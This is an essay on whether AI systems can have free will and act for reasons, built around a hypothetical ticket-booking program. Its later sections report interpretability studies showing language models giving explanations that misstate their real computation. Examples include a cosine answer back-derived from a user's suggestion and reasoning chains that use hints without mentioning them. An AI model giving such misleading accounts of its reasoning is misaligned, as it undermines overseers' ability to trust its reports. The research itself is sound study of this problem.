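*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes other ways of picking a token. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In nucleus sampling, it samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the two trains together reach 0.91, so the software drops the option of asking the user, and the trains' probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Whoever chose that threshold has removed one of the program's three alternatives without changing the model.

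An ordinary computer gets its "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed. Suppose the rule gives 0.80. At a temperature of 1, numbers up to 0.67 stand for the slow train and numbers from there to 0.91 for the fast one, so the program buys the fast ticket. At a temperature of 0.5, the program would have bought the slow ticket on the same number. If an engineer uses the same seed again and the computation is identical down to the rounding, the whole run repeats, including the program's message about why it bought that ticket.

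The engineer could replace the seed with a physically random source, which might leave open what the program buys. But the number would still come from outside the model, so the program would lack the power to determine itself that Scotus attributed to the will.

The random draw doesn't give the program more control either, because the number drawn has nothing to do with the prices or the user's interview. At a temperature close to 0, the program always takes the option it scored highest, while at 1 it picks a different option in a third of its runs. If the scores reflect how well each option serves the user, raising the temperature weakens the influence of her reasons on the purchase.

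### The luck objection

Libertarians face the same difficulty about people. If a traveller could have bought either ticket given exactly the same past, nothing about her seems to explain why she bought one rather than the other. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this the problem of present luck, and List notes in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that the libertarian Robert Kane also recognises it.

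A libertarian can answer that reasons may cause a decision without guaranteeing it, as Elena's stronger reasons did. But a booking program with a physically random source fits much of this description. Its higher score for the slow train makes that purchase more likely and usually leads to it. A libertarian who thinks Elena is free and the program is not has to find some other difference between them, which might be that she understands her reasons or that she settles the matter herself.

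Compatibilists avoid this problem because they don't require the decision to be open when the person makes it. They still face Caruso's objection from "constitutive luck", that factors beyond our control make us who we are.

### List's three conditions

List wants to keep the requirement of alternatives without relying on chance. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

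- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

He means these conditions to match ordinary practice. A judge asks whether the defendant planned the crime or was sleepwalking, not whether he could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character. Nobody would have free will if it required either of those abilities.

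List keeps the second condition, although Dennett sometimes argued that free will does not require it. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who supposedly told the Church authorities that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticisms, and whom we still regard as acting freely. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

List supports the third condition by observing that we usually influence people more effectively by giving them information or motives than by interfering with their brains. Similarly, a user who wants a different ticket tells the program that her time matters, since she would not get the ticket by editing its weights.

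The argument that an AI system has alternatives starts from how we explain what agents do. In giving an intentional explanation, we assume that the agent has several options and chooses one by evaluating them against its goals. Political scientists who explain why someone voted for one party, for example, assume that she could have voted for another. If the best explanation of the booking program is intentional, List thinks we should accept that the program has options too.

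List does not think a program has to be unpredictable to have free will. He prefers drinks without alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order, but he thinks he still chooses it. The program also does not have to start tasks on its own. Its agency might be dormant between requests, like that of a hibernating animal. Free will would belong to the whole choosing system and not to the computer as a physical device, just as we attribute it to a person and not to her brain. List accepts that companies can have free will on similar grounds and that it comes in degrees. He does not claim that any existing AI system has it.

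### Four states of one computer

List argues that a deterministic program can have more than one option because a system can be deterministic when we describe it in full detail and indeterministic when we describe it by its goals and beliefs. For example, a computer might have only four complete states, each specifying every digit in its memory, with a fixed rule leading from each state to one purchase.

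| Complete state | Goals | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To save money and to arrive early | Slow train |
| 2 | To save money and to arrive early | Fast train |
| 3 | Only to save money | Slow train |
| 4 | Only to save money | Slow train |

States 1 and 2 might differ only in the seed. Anyone who knows the complete state can say what the program will buy. Someone who knows only that it wants both to save money and to arrive early can't say, because that description fits states that lead to different trains. The program is therefore deterministic at the level of digits and indeterministic at the level of agency. This breaks no law of physics, and the program's goals still depend entirely on its digits.

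States 3 and 4 raise a difficulty for List. In them the program's only goal is to save money, so it has just one possible future even at the level of agency, and List says that free will is incompatible with determinism at that level. But he also says that a man with a settled dislike of alcohol chooses freely. If every brain state that realises this dislike leads to a soft drink, the man also has only one possible future at the level of agency. If a few of them lead to a beer, his alternatives are real in List's sense, but only a difference in his neurons explains why he orders a beer on one evening and not on the others, which again looks like luck.

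List replies that having an option is different from being random. He holds that an agent is responsible for choosing A if it endorses A, could have chosen B, and has an intention that makes the difference to what it does. The intention needs to lead to A only in circumstances close to the actual ones, so the agent can still be responsible even if a few unusual brain states would lead to a beer. MacBride (2023) writes in *Choice Paralysis* that List and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz also hold that free will requires the ability to act otherwise, but not the ability to do so with endorsement.

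This answer works well for ordinary cases, since nobody would call it luck that a man ordered what he likes. But his liking and his intention mostly explain why it isn't luck, and it is hard to see what the unusual states that lead to a beer add to his freedom. The answer also reverses the usual idea about sampling, because if the program's scores show what it endorses, its least free purchases are those in which the draw overrides the highest score.

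### Is the openness only ignorance?

In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) argues that List's alternatives disappear once we take determinism seriously. He imagines a physical system with three possible starting states, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each leads by a fixed law to one outcome. The second and third correspond to the same state of the agent but lead to different actions. Given only the agent's state, the action that follows from the second starting state has a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375, and the other has a probability of 0.625, so both seem possible.

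However, in a deterministic world the past and the laws have already put the system into exactly one starting state. If we give that state a probability of 1 and the others 0, the agent has only one possible future. Gebharter concludes that probabilities between 0 and 1 represent somebody's ignorance of the physical state. Such ignorance could explain why an agent feels free without making the agent free.

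List replies, first, that scientists should accept whatever their best theories at each level need, including alternatives at the level of agency. Second, he says that indeterminism at that level means only that the agent's state, described at that level, does not fix what comes next, and that learning about neurons or digits doesn't change this. Third, he says there may be no lowest level to settle whether the agent has alternatives. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

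The last reply doesn't help the booking program. An engineer can save its entire memory and restart it from there with the same inputs. If it buys the fast train ticket once, it will do so on every restart, whatever physical states underlie the digits. Jesús Zamora made a similar point in a comment on a blog post by List. Two exact copies of a deterministic system must do the same thing next, so he concludes that a higher-level description that leaves open what they will do is incomplete.

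In Zamora's example, knowing the temperature, pressure and wind speed over every square metre of the earth might not settle whether it will rain somewhere tomorrow. That wouldn't mean the atmosphere has several real futures. Similarly, if we know only the shape of a die in the air and roughly how someone threw it, any of six faces might come up, but its exact speed and spin might allow only one.

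List would not say that the weather or a die has free will, because neither has goals. He also distinguishes the indeterminism of chance from the indeterminism of available options. The table of four states shows that determinism at one level is consistent with several possibilities at another, but it doesn't show whether those possibilities are chance outcomes or options, since two possible futures look the same in either case. The reason for regarding them as options has to come from our theories about agents.

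The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether those theories need real options or only options that the agent believes it has. List points out that economists distinguish the options available to a shopper from the smaller set she considers. Suppose the railway also sells a £28 ticket with a change at York, but the program's search misses it. The ticket was still available, but this seems to mean only that the railway would have sold it if the program had asked. Many compatibilists are content with that kind of possibility, but List says that defining free will by it weakens the idea. *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* argues that List remains committed to such a hypothetical kind of possibility, despite his attempts to avoid it.

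Other critics also think the levels argument misses the main question. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is formally consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate. *Compatibilist libertarianism* argues that he does not address the traditional problem of free will. According to *No easy compatibilism*, compatibilists who say that people can do otherwise have usually had to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many philosophers find this too much to accept. List denies neither, and his approach is attractive because it seems to give up so little. But someone who asks whether she could have acted otherwise, with the past and the laws exactly as they are, is asking about the complete state, and Gebharter is right that a deterministic system has only one possible future from that state.

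Whether the program is a free cause therefore depends, as it did for Aristotle's doctor, on what we count as a condition for its acting. If we count only its goals, its beliefs and the prices, it may be able to buy either ticket, but not if we also count every digit in its memory. Suárez's definition includes everything required for acting.

### The chess computer and our own limits

List denies that a chess computer has free will, although it seems to choose between options when it considers the legal moves, ranks them and plays the best. He thinks we can explain its behavior just as well with a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice, and that the same kind of explanation works for a thermostat. In his view, we should attribute free will only when treating something as a choice-maker is clearly the better explanation. He adds that this could be true of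 an AI system so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible".

It is doubtful whether this excludes the chess computer. List himself notes that if we need the program's ranking of moves to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the choice. Without the ranking, the rule would be a list of positions far too long to write out. Even the chess programs Dennett discussed in 1971 would seem to qualify by the test of practical infeasibility.

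The test also appears to make free will depend on our ability to predict the program. Suppose that next year a faster computer lets engineers predict every purchase from the weights. It would be absurd to say that the program had lost its free will. List can reply, as he does about agency, that the need for an intentional explanation is only evidence. But if that need arises from a lack of computing power, it is poor evidence, because it reflects the engineers' limits and not a feature of the program. Weather is also hard to forecast, but that isn't evidence that it has free will.

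List's condition of causal control is a better test. It concerns whether a program's purchases follow its goals and stay the same when irrelevant digits change, which doesn't depend on what anyone can calculate. But an ordinary chess program passes it, since reversing its evaluation changes the move it plays and moving it to another computer does not. I think List should therefore put the chess computer near the bottom of his scale of degrees instead of leaving it off. Free will would then be much more common than most people suppose, and critics would say he had made it too easy to have.

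### Martela's claim about existing agents

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some AI agents already meet all three of List's conditions. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples, Voyager and Spitenik. Voyager is a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik is a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela thinks the only viable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He believes the same of current language-model agents in general.

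Martela calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes. List prefers not to use the distinction because he worries that it makes functional free will sound like a lesser version, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agency.

Spitenik can illustrate what List's conditions mean, but it can't be evidence about real machines, because its behaviour is made up. Voyager is a better case. Martela describes agents of this type as creating goals for themselves, breaking them into plans and changing tactics in response to feedback. If Voyager needs wood to make a tool, we can predict from its goals and knowledge that it will look for trees, without assuming that it could have done something else in exactly the same state. A successful prediction is therefore evidence for intentional agency, and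 experiments that change Voyager's goals could support causal control. These experiments would support alternative possibilities only in the sense that Voyager would have acted differently if its goals had been different.

### Owned commitments

Keshet rejects claims like Martela's for reasons other than the programs' determinism. He thinks the free will that matters for responsibility requires an agent to undertake commitments and to regard its actions as its own, and doesn't depend on indeterminism. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she kept or broke it, and can defend or disown what she did. A person who deliberately deceives a friend expresses a commitment, however bad, and is open to blame, unlike someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure.

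Keshet argues that language models have no such commitments. The software draws each token from a learned distribution, and nothing in the system endorses the result. He says the same about models that reason in several steps before they answer. With a method called self-consistency, for example, the software might compare the trains ten times and take the most common answer. If seven runs favour the slow train, it buys a ticket for that train. Counting the answers makes the purchase more reliable, but Keshet still considers this statistical selection, because the program does not recognise the alternatives as competing reasons or adopt one as its own conclusion.

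Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. But List's account doesn't need sampling, because it bases alternatives on the best explanation of the agent's behaviour. If the operator sets the temperature close to 0, the random draw no longer makes a difference, and we can still ask whether the program chose the slow train. Keshet's argument therefore depends on his claims about commitment.

Some of his support for those claims is weak. He describes training as the prediction of human text and says that sampling plays no part in it, which leaves out training by reward. He also says that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, so a tester would have to show the model both statements and see how it responds to find out whether it lacks this capacity.

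We could test the booking program for commitments in a similar way. Suppose it tells the user on Monday that it will move her to the fast train if the fare falls below £60, and on Wednesday the fare drops to £55. A tester could check whether the program makes the change without a reminder and, if it misses the drop, whether it later notices, tells the user and tries to put things right. A program that had only learned to write sentences that sound like promises would probably fail. Keshet could reply that even a program that passed would be committed only in the eyes of its user, because the promise would mean nothing to the program itself. That objection would be about whether the program understands what it says, and wouldn't depend on sampling or a lack of alternatives.

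MacBride also thinks meaning is the difficulty, and argues that List's agent might be unable to choose at all. Someone who wants to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond may want to copy the desk Thoreau had there, or to go to the pond and build a replica there. An observer can't tell which from her words, but she knows. MacBride believes that conscious experience gives her thought its definite meaning. Since List's account leaves out experience, his agent's thoughts might have no definite meaning, and the agent could end up in "choice paralysis". But an agent can act on an ambiguous goal. If the user asks for the cheapest trip, the program will still buy a ticket even if it has no definite view about whether the trip includes a hotel. At worst, there will be no fact about which of two reasons it acted on.

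*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue goals flexibly without human intervention at the time. It reserves strong free will for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in light of values, which it says no current AI system can do. It warns that without this restriction, developers will be able to say "the system decided, not us". However, it is mistaken in claiming that List treats descriptions of goals and beliefs as mere summaries without causal force, because his causal control condition requires those states to make a difference to what the system does.

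List separates free will from moral responsibility, so the warning about developers, though reasonable, does not apply to his view. Even if the booking program had free will in his sense, the company that supplied it could not escape blame for the user's missed interview just by pointing to that. Martela comes closer to what the critics fear, because he says that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. But he agrees that free will is not enough for responsibility, and in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* he says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave. If so, they are responsible for those instructions whether or not the program is free.

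## What experiments inside language models show about their reasons

The booking program's closing message gives saving money as the reason for choosing the slow train. A tester can check whether a state with that content caused the choice by swapping the prices or reordering the list. Researchers can also look inside the model. They read the numbers it computes between its input and its output, change some of them, and check whether the output changes. In this way they have found internal states that affect the output as their content would lead us to expect. They have also found cases where models described steps they did not carry out.

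### Reading a state and changing it

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the usual tool for reading them, a small separate network called a probe. Researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations from one layer, and train the probe to label them true or false. The probe receives only the activations, so if it labels new sentences correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth.

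A probe trained to detect truth in a language model may be detecting something else. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann later found that it failed on negated ones. Friedman and Duede add that a probe might be detecting what experts widely believe, since experts would also believe most of the true statements in a training set.

Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A speedometer tracks a car's speed, but moving the needle doesn't make the car go faster. To test for causation, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its output changes.

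Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that seemed to represent it. They replaced this pattern with the one the model computes for California when the question mentions Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

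Finding such states is hard because a single number inside a model usually contributes to many unrelated calculations. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million components called features. Many of these respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features led to an output in the substitute, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model. This gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their examples show what can happen inside a model but not how often it happens.

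### A rhyme chosen before the line

In one example, the language model Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Because the model produces one word at a time, the researchers had expected it to start the line without a planned ending and choose a rhyme only on reaching the end.

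Changing these features changed the line the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words earlier in the line that led up to "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model would normally have written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the rabbit poem, this kind of change had an effect only at the line-break token.

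So a state about a word the model had not yet written helped determine the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

It is less clear that the state is an intention. The philosopher Iwan Williams, whose argument Friedman and Duede discuss, accepts that such states concern later outcomes and help to bring them about. But the rhyme the model doesn't use still influences the line, and he thinks a real intention would commit the model more firmly. Friedman and Duede reply that people also carry out a plan in ways that keep a second plan available. Someone who books a refundable ticket for this reason still intends to travel.

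### Explanations that don't match the calculation

Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once and answered 95. One group of features estimated the sum at somewhere near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another group used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

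Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the features that do the sum developed because they helped it produce correct answers. Carrying the 1 does give 95, so the explanation justifies the answer well, but it is false as an account of how the model reached it.

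In another example, Haiku gave a false account that hid an influence users would want to know about. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine, but it gave the value as 0.8. The features indicate that it got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5, though its written working went from the cosine to the answer.

When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Haiku's working led to the new number. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose these problems, and they could not trace why the model used the suggestion.

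### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Other researchers have tested for hidden influences on many questions without looking inside the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual method. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. If it switches to that option, a second language model judges whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Searching for keywords would be less reliable, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it.

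The results matter most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and found that the models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

The figures depend heavily on the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall rate of 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet as the judge and 82.6 per cent with a different automatic classifier. For hints that encourage the model to agree with somebody, the two scoring methods differ by 43 percentage points. A rougher keyword count suggests that models acknowledge hints more often in their working than in the answer the user reads. If the booking program behaved the same way, its notes before the purchase would be better evidence of its reasons than its closing message.

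*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Suppose someone tells a student that the answer is B, and she then works through an argument for B. She would have dropped B if the argument had failed. Both the hint and the argument influenced her, so an account that gives only the argument is incomplete but not false. A tester could check whether the argument mattered by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes, as with the booking program's written comparison of the trains. Sometimes the answer may not change. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a study in which probes showed that models settled on an answer early and kept writing out reasoning anyway.

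### Detecting a state that someone has inserted

A model could also give false explanations because it has no access to the states that produced its output. To test for access, researchers insert a state and ask the model about it. For example, they can record the activations when the model is about to answer "Tell me about lightning" and subtract the average activations for a hundred other subjects. The difference is a pattern for lightning, which they can add to the activations during an unrelated conversation. They tell the model that somebody may have inserted a thought and ask whether it detects one.

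*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it had detected an injected thought and correctly named it. It did so before the inserted pattern had affected its words in a way that could reveal the answer, so it must have been responding to something in its activations, not just reading what it had written. Other models also did this, but less often.

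An inserted pattern can also make a model output a word when the model has detected nothing, so the scoring has to be strict. Under the rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model fails if it denies detecting a thought and then adds that it is just having its "usual thoughts" about lightning. The prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) states that half the trials contain an inserted thought and requires the model to begin its answer with 1 for no or 2 for yes. A model that always began with 2 would be right half the time, so correct detections are evidence only if the model answers 2 less often on trials without an inserted thought.

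A model's denial can also be misleading. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, inserted concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, detecting only 0.3 per cent of the insertions. After reading a document which argued that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9 per cent. Its false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that the document had not simply made it readier to say yes. Even when the model denied an insertion, its middle layers contained clear signs of it, but these faded in the last few layers, before the model answered.

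The model was much worse at naming the concept. If all nine concepts were equally common, a report that always identified the right one would carry about 3.17 bits of information. The model's reports carried 0.61 bits normally and 1.05 bits after the document. Knowing that a thought about lightning is present is also much less than knowing why one bought a ticket.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

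In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that connects reports with reasoning more directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. They calculated, for each layer,

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token at that layer, and *h*(final) is the last layer's list for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list would change the second. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts so that the result reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one sentence. By combining J with the table that converts the last layer into token scores, they found a direction in the activations for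 each token in the vocabulary. The further the activations lie in the "soccer" direction, the more disposed the model is to say "soccer", now or later.

They then swapped the strengths of two concepts in the model's activations. For instance, if the activations measured 5 in the "soccer" direction and 1 in the "rugby" direction, they would change these to 1 and 5 and leave everything else alone. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the swap changed its answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby".

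The same method changed reasoning steps that the model never wrote down. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the unwritten "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the replacement produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

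Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then the number of legs. If the pattern for "ant" already contained a bit of "6", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

In one experiment, the researchers showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They told it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and to reply with one letter. "Repeat" was strongly present in the model's activations when the outcome was happy, and "switch" when it was sad. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" in the activations reversed the model's choice in both cases. This comes close to meeting List's condition of causal control, although the researchers had told the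 model which considerations to weigh.

### Reports and actions that use different states

The study's most important result for the booking program concerns passages in Spanish. The researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations and gave the model four kinds of task:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
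| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether it changes language partway, after the researchers add a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model must have used information about the language in all four tasks, since it continued the passage in Spanish and detected the French sentence. But the state that determined its answers about the language was different from the one that kept it writing in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues found the same division with line lengths. Altering the model's count of the characters in a line changed its answer about the count from 46 to 65, but did not change where it broke the line when continuing the text.

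A booking program could likewise have a state that represents the lower price and makes it write "because it was cheaper", even though something else determines which ticket it buys.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on how language models work internally, repeated some of these experiments on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he says he reproduced the core claims and found a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks could be due to an error or to a less capable model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so his replication did not confirm that the model took the steps in order. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic's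 models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with some analyses of the newer Opus 4.6.

### Invented reasons in people

People also give reasons that did not produce their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph and asked why they had chosen that face. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the face they had rejected had. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness, and the sincere invention of explanations confabulation.

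In their contribution to the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare choice blindness with Haiku's account of how it did addition. They also mention that a visual illusion can change what people say they see without necessarily changing how they move their hands, which resembles the case of the model that named French but went on writing in Spanish. They think people can genuinely introspect, mostly on slow, step-by-step reasoning.

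The photograph experiment is compatible with people acting for reasons. The participants may have had good reasons for their original choices, and the switch shows only that their explanations did not depend on remembering them. Likewise, a program that gives a false explanation may still have acted for some other reason. But researchers can rerun the program with one state changed, which nobody can do with a person.

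### When an internal state counts as a belief

Finding a state that affects an answer is not enough to show that the model believes anything. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, whose proposal Friedman and Duede report, set four standards for calling an internal state a belief. For the booking program's supposed belief that the slow train is cheaper, they would require the following:

- Accuracy: states of this kind are mostly true where we would expect the program to know the facts.
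- Coherence: the state fits with others, so that the program does not also represent the fast train as cheaper.
- Uniformity: the program represents things as true in the same way whether they concern fares, rivers or chess.
- Use: the state helps to produce what the program does.

Existing evidence meets these standards only in part. Marks and Tegmark found a direction in the activations of large models that separates true statements from false ones in several datasets. They could make a model treat a false statement as true by changing the activations. Friedman and Duede count this as support for accuracy and uniformity, but report that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about use unclear. There is good evidence that Haiku uses its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The feature is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal's 36th volume from the journal's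 founding date, and replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. But the feature represents only one fact about last digits, and a belief has to fit with many other beliefs.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 for what he calls propositional interpretability, which means describing what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the slow train is cheaper or wanting the user to save money. One aim would be to log these attitudes as they change. The method Gurnee and colleagues use gives a list of words. If it found "slow", "fast" and "cheaper" at the moment of purchase, a tester still wouldn't know which train the program had linked with "cheaper", or whether it believed that train was cheaper or was only considering the possibility.

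### Whether looking inside is enough

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside can't settle such questions without careful study of behaviour. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true for the purpose at hand. The booking program might rely on an old timetable when it buys a refundable £35 ticket, but check the timetable again before buying a non-refundable £900 one. A belief should change with the evidence and not with the stakes, so this would suggest that the program had only accepted the timetable. To tell belief from acceptance, testers have to vary both the evidence and the stakes and watch what the program does. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones would probably miss the difference.

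They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also describe experiments by Geng and colleagues in which models' stated opinions and choices both shifted after the models read and argued about a subject for a long time. The researchers found this without examining the models' internals. The finding also suggests that a state with a clear role in a one-line prompt might have a different role after hours of conversation.

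This is a strong objection to relying on probes. It is weaker against interventions, because their effects appear in behaviour, and the Spanish experiment compared that behaviour across four tasks. Studying behaviour alone also has limits. The method Haiku used and the method it described both give 95, so no one could have told from the correct answer that its explanation was wrong. Friedman and Duede accept that internal research is worth doing, and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation.

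The two kinds of evidence could be combined to test the booking program. If a tester found a state that seems to represent the slow train as cheaper, she could reverse it just before the purchase, without changing the prices on the page, and see which ticket the program buys. In a separate run, she could let the program buy the slow ticket as usual and reverse the state only while it writes its closing message. The separate run is needed because the message in the first run might change just because the program bought a different ticket.

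| Ticket | Stated reason | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The lower price led to the purchase and to the explanation |
| Changes | Stays the same | The lower price led to the purchase, but the program would have given that reason anyway |
| Stays the same | Changes | The program can report the lower price but did not buy the ticket because of it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The price had no influence, or the tester has found the wrong state |

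She would need to repeat both runs on other journeys, with different prices, stakes and wording, before relying on the result. In a long task, the program may also have written "slow train cheaper" in its notes an hour earlier. If it rereads that line before buying the ticket, it can recover the fact even after she has reversed the state, so she would have to change the notes as well.

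## Whether acting for reasons requires understanding or consciousness

Suppose the tester repeats both runs on a thousand journeys, and reversing the price state nearly always changes both the ticket the program buys and the reason it states. Some philosophers would still deny that the program buys tickets for reasons. They would accept that a state connected with low prices plays the right functional role in the program, but say that the program doesn't understand what a price is, or that nothing in it amounts to thinking. If they are right, a system could pass every functional test and still not be a rational cause.

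### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle developed his argument in response to a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle calls this claim "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

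Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He recognizes the Chinese symbols only by their shapes, and uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the outgoing ones answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. People outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

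The argument has three premises:

1. A program works on symbols by their shape and order (their syntax).
2. A mind has thoughts that are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough to produce semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to establish the third premise, since Searle has everything the program could give him and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target is functionalism in general. If he is right, the booking program's price state could guide every purchase correctly without being about prices.

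Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards human bodies and brains as machines. He thinks brains produce understanding through their particular chemistry and structure, much as plants carry out photosynthesis. Some other material might produce understanding too, but only if it had the same causal powers. A program doesn't specify any causal powers, since the same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or in a man's head.

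### Whether the whole system understands

Defenders of strong AI reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

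Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that if the man in the Chinese room contains the whole system, he must understand whatever it understands. But a computer can simulate a second computer that stores a password. The password is then inside the first computer, although none of the first computer's own programs can use it. Similarly, the man might be unable to use what the system in his head understands. Searle's better objection is that his opponents' only evidence of a second understanding is the system's correct answers, and whether those answers show understanding is exactly what is in dispute. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the question, but it gives no reason to think that anything else understands Chinese.

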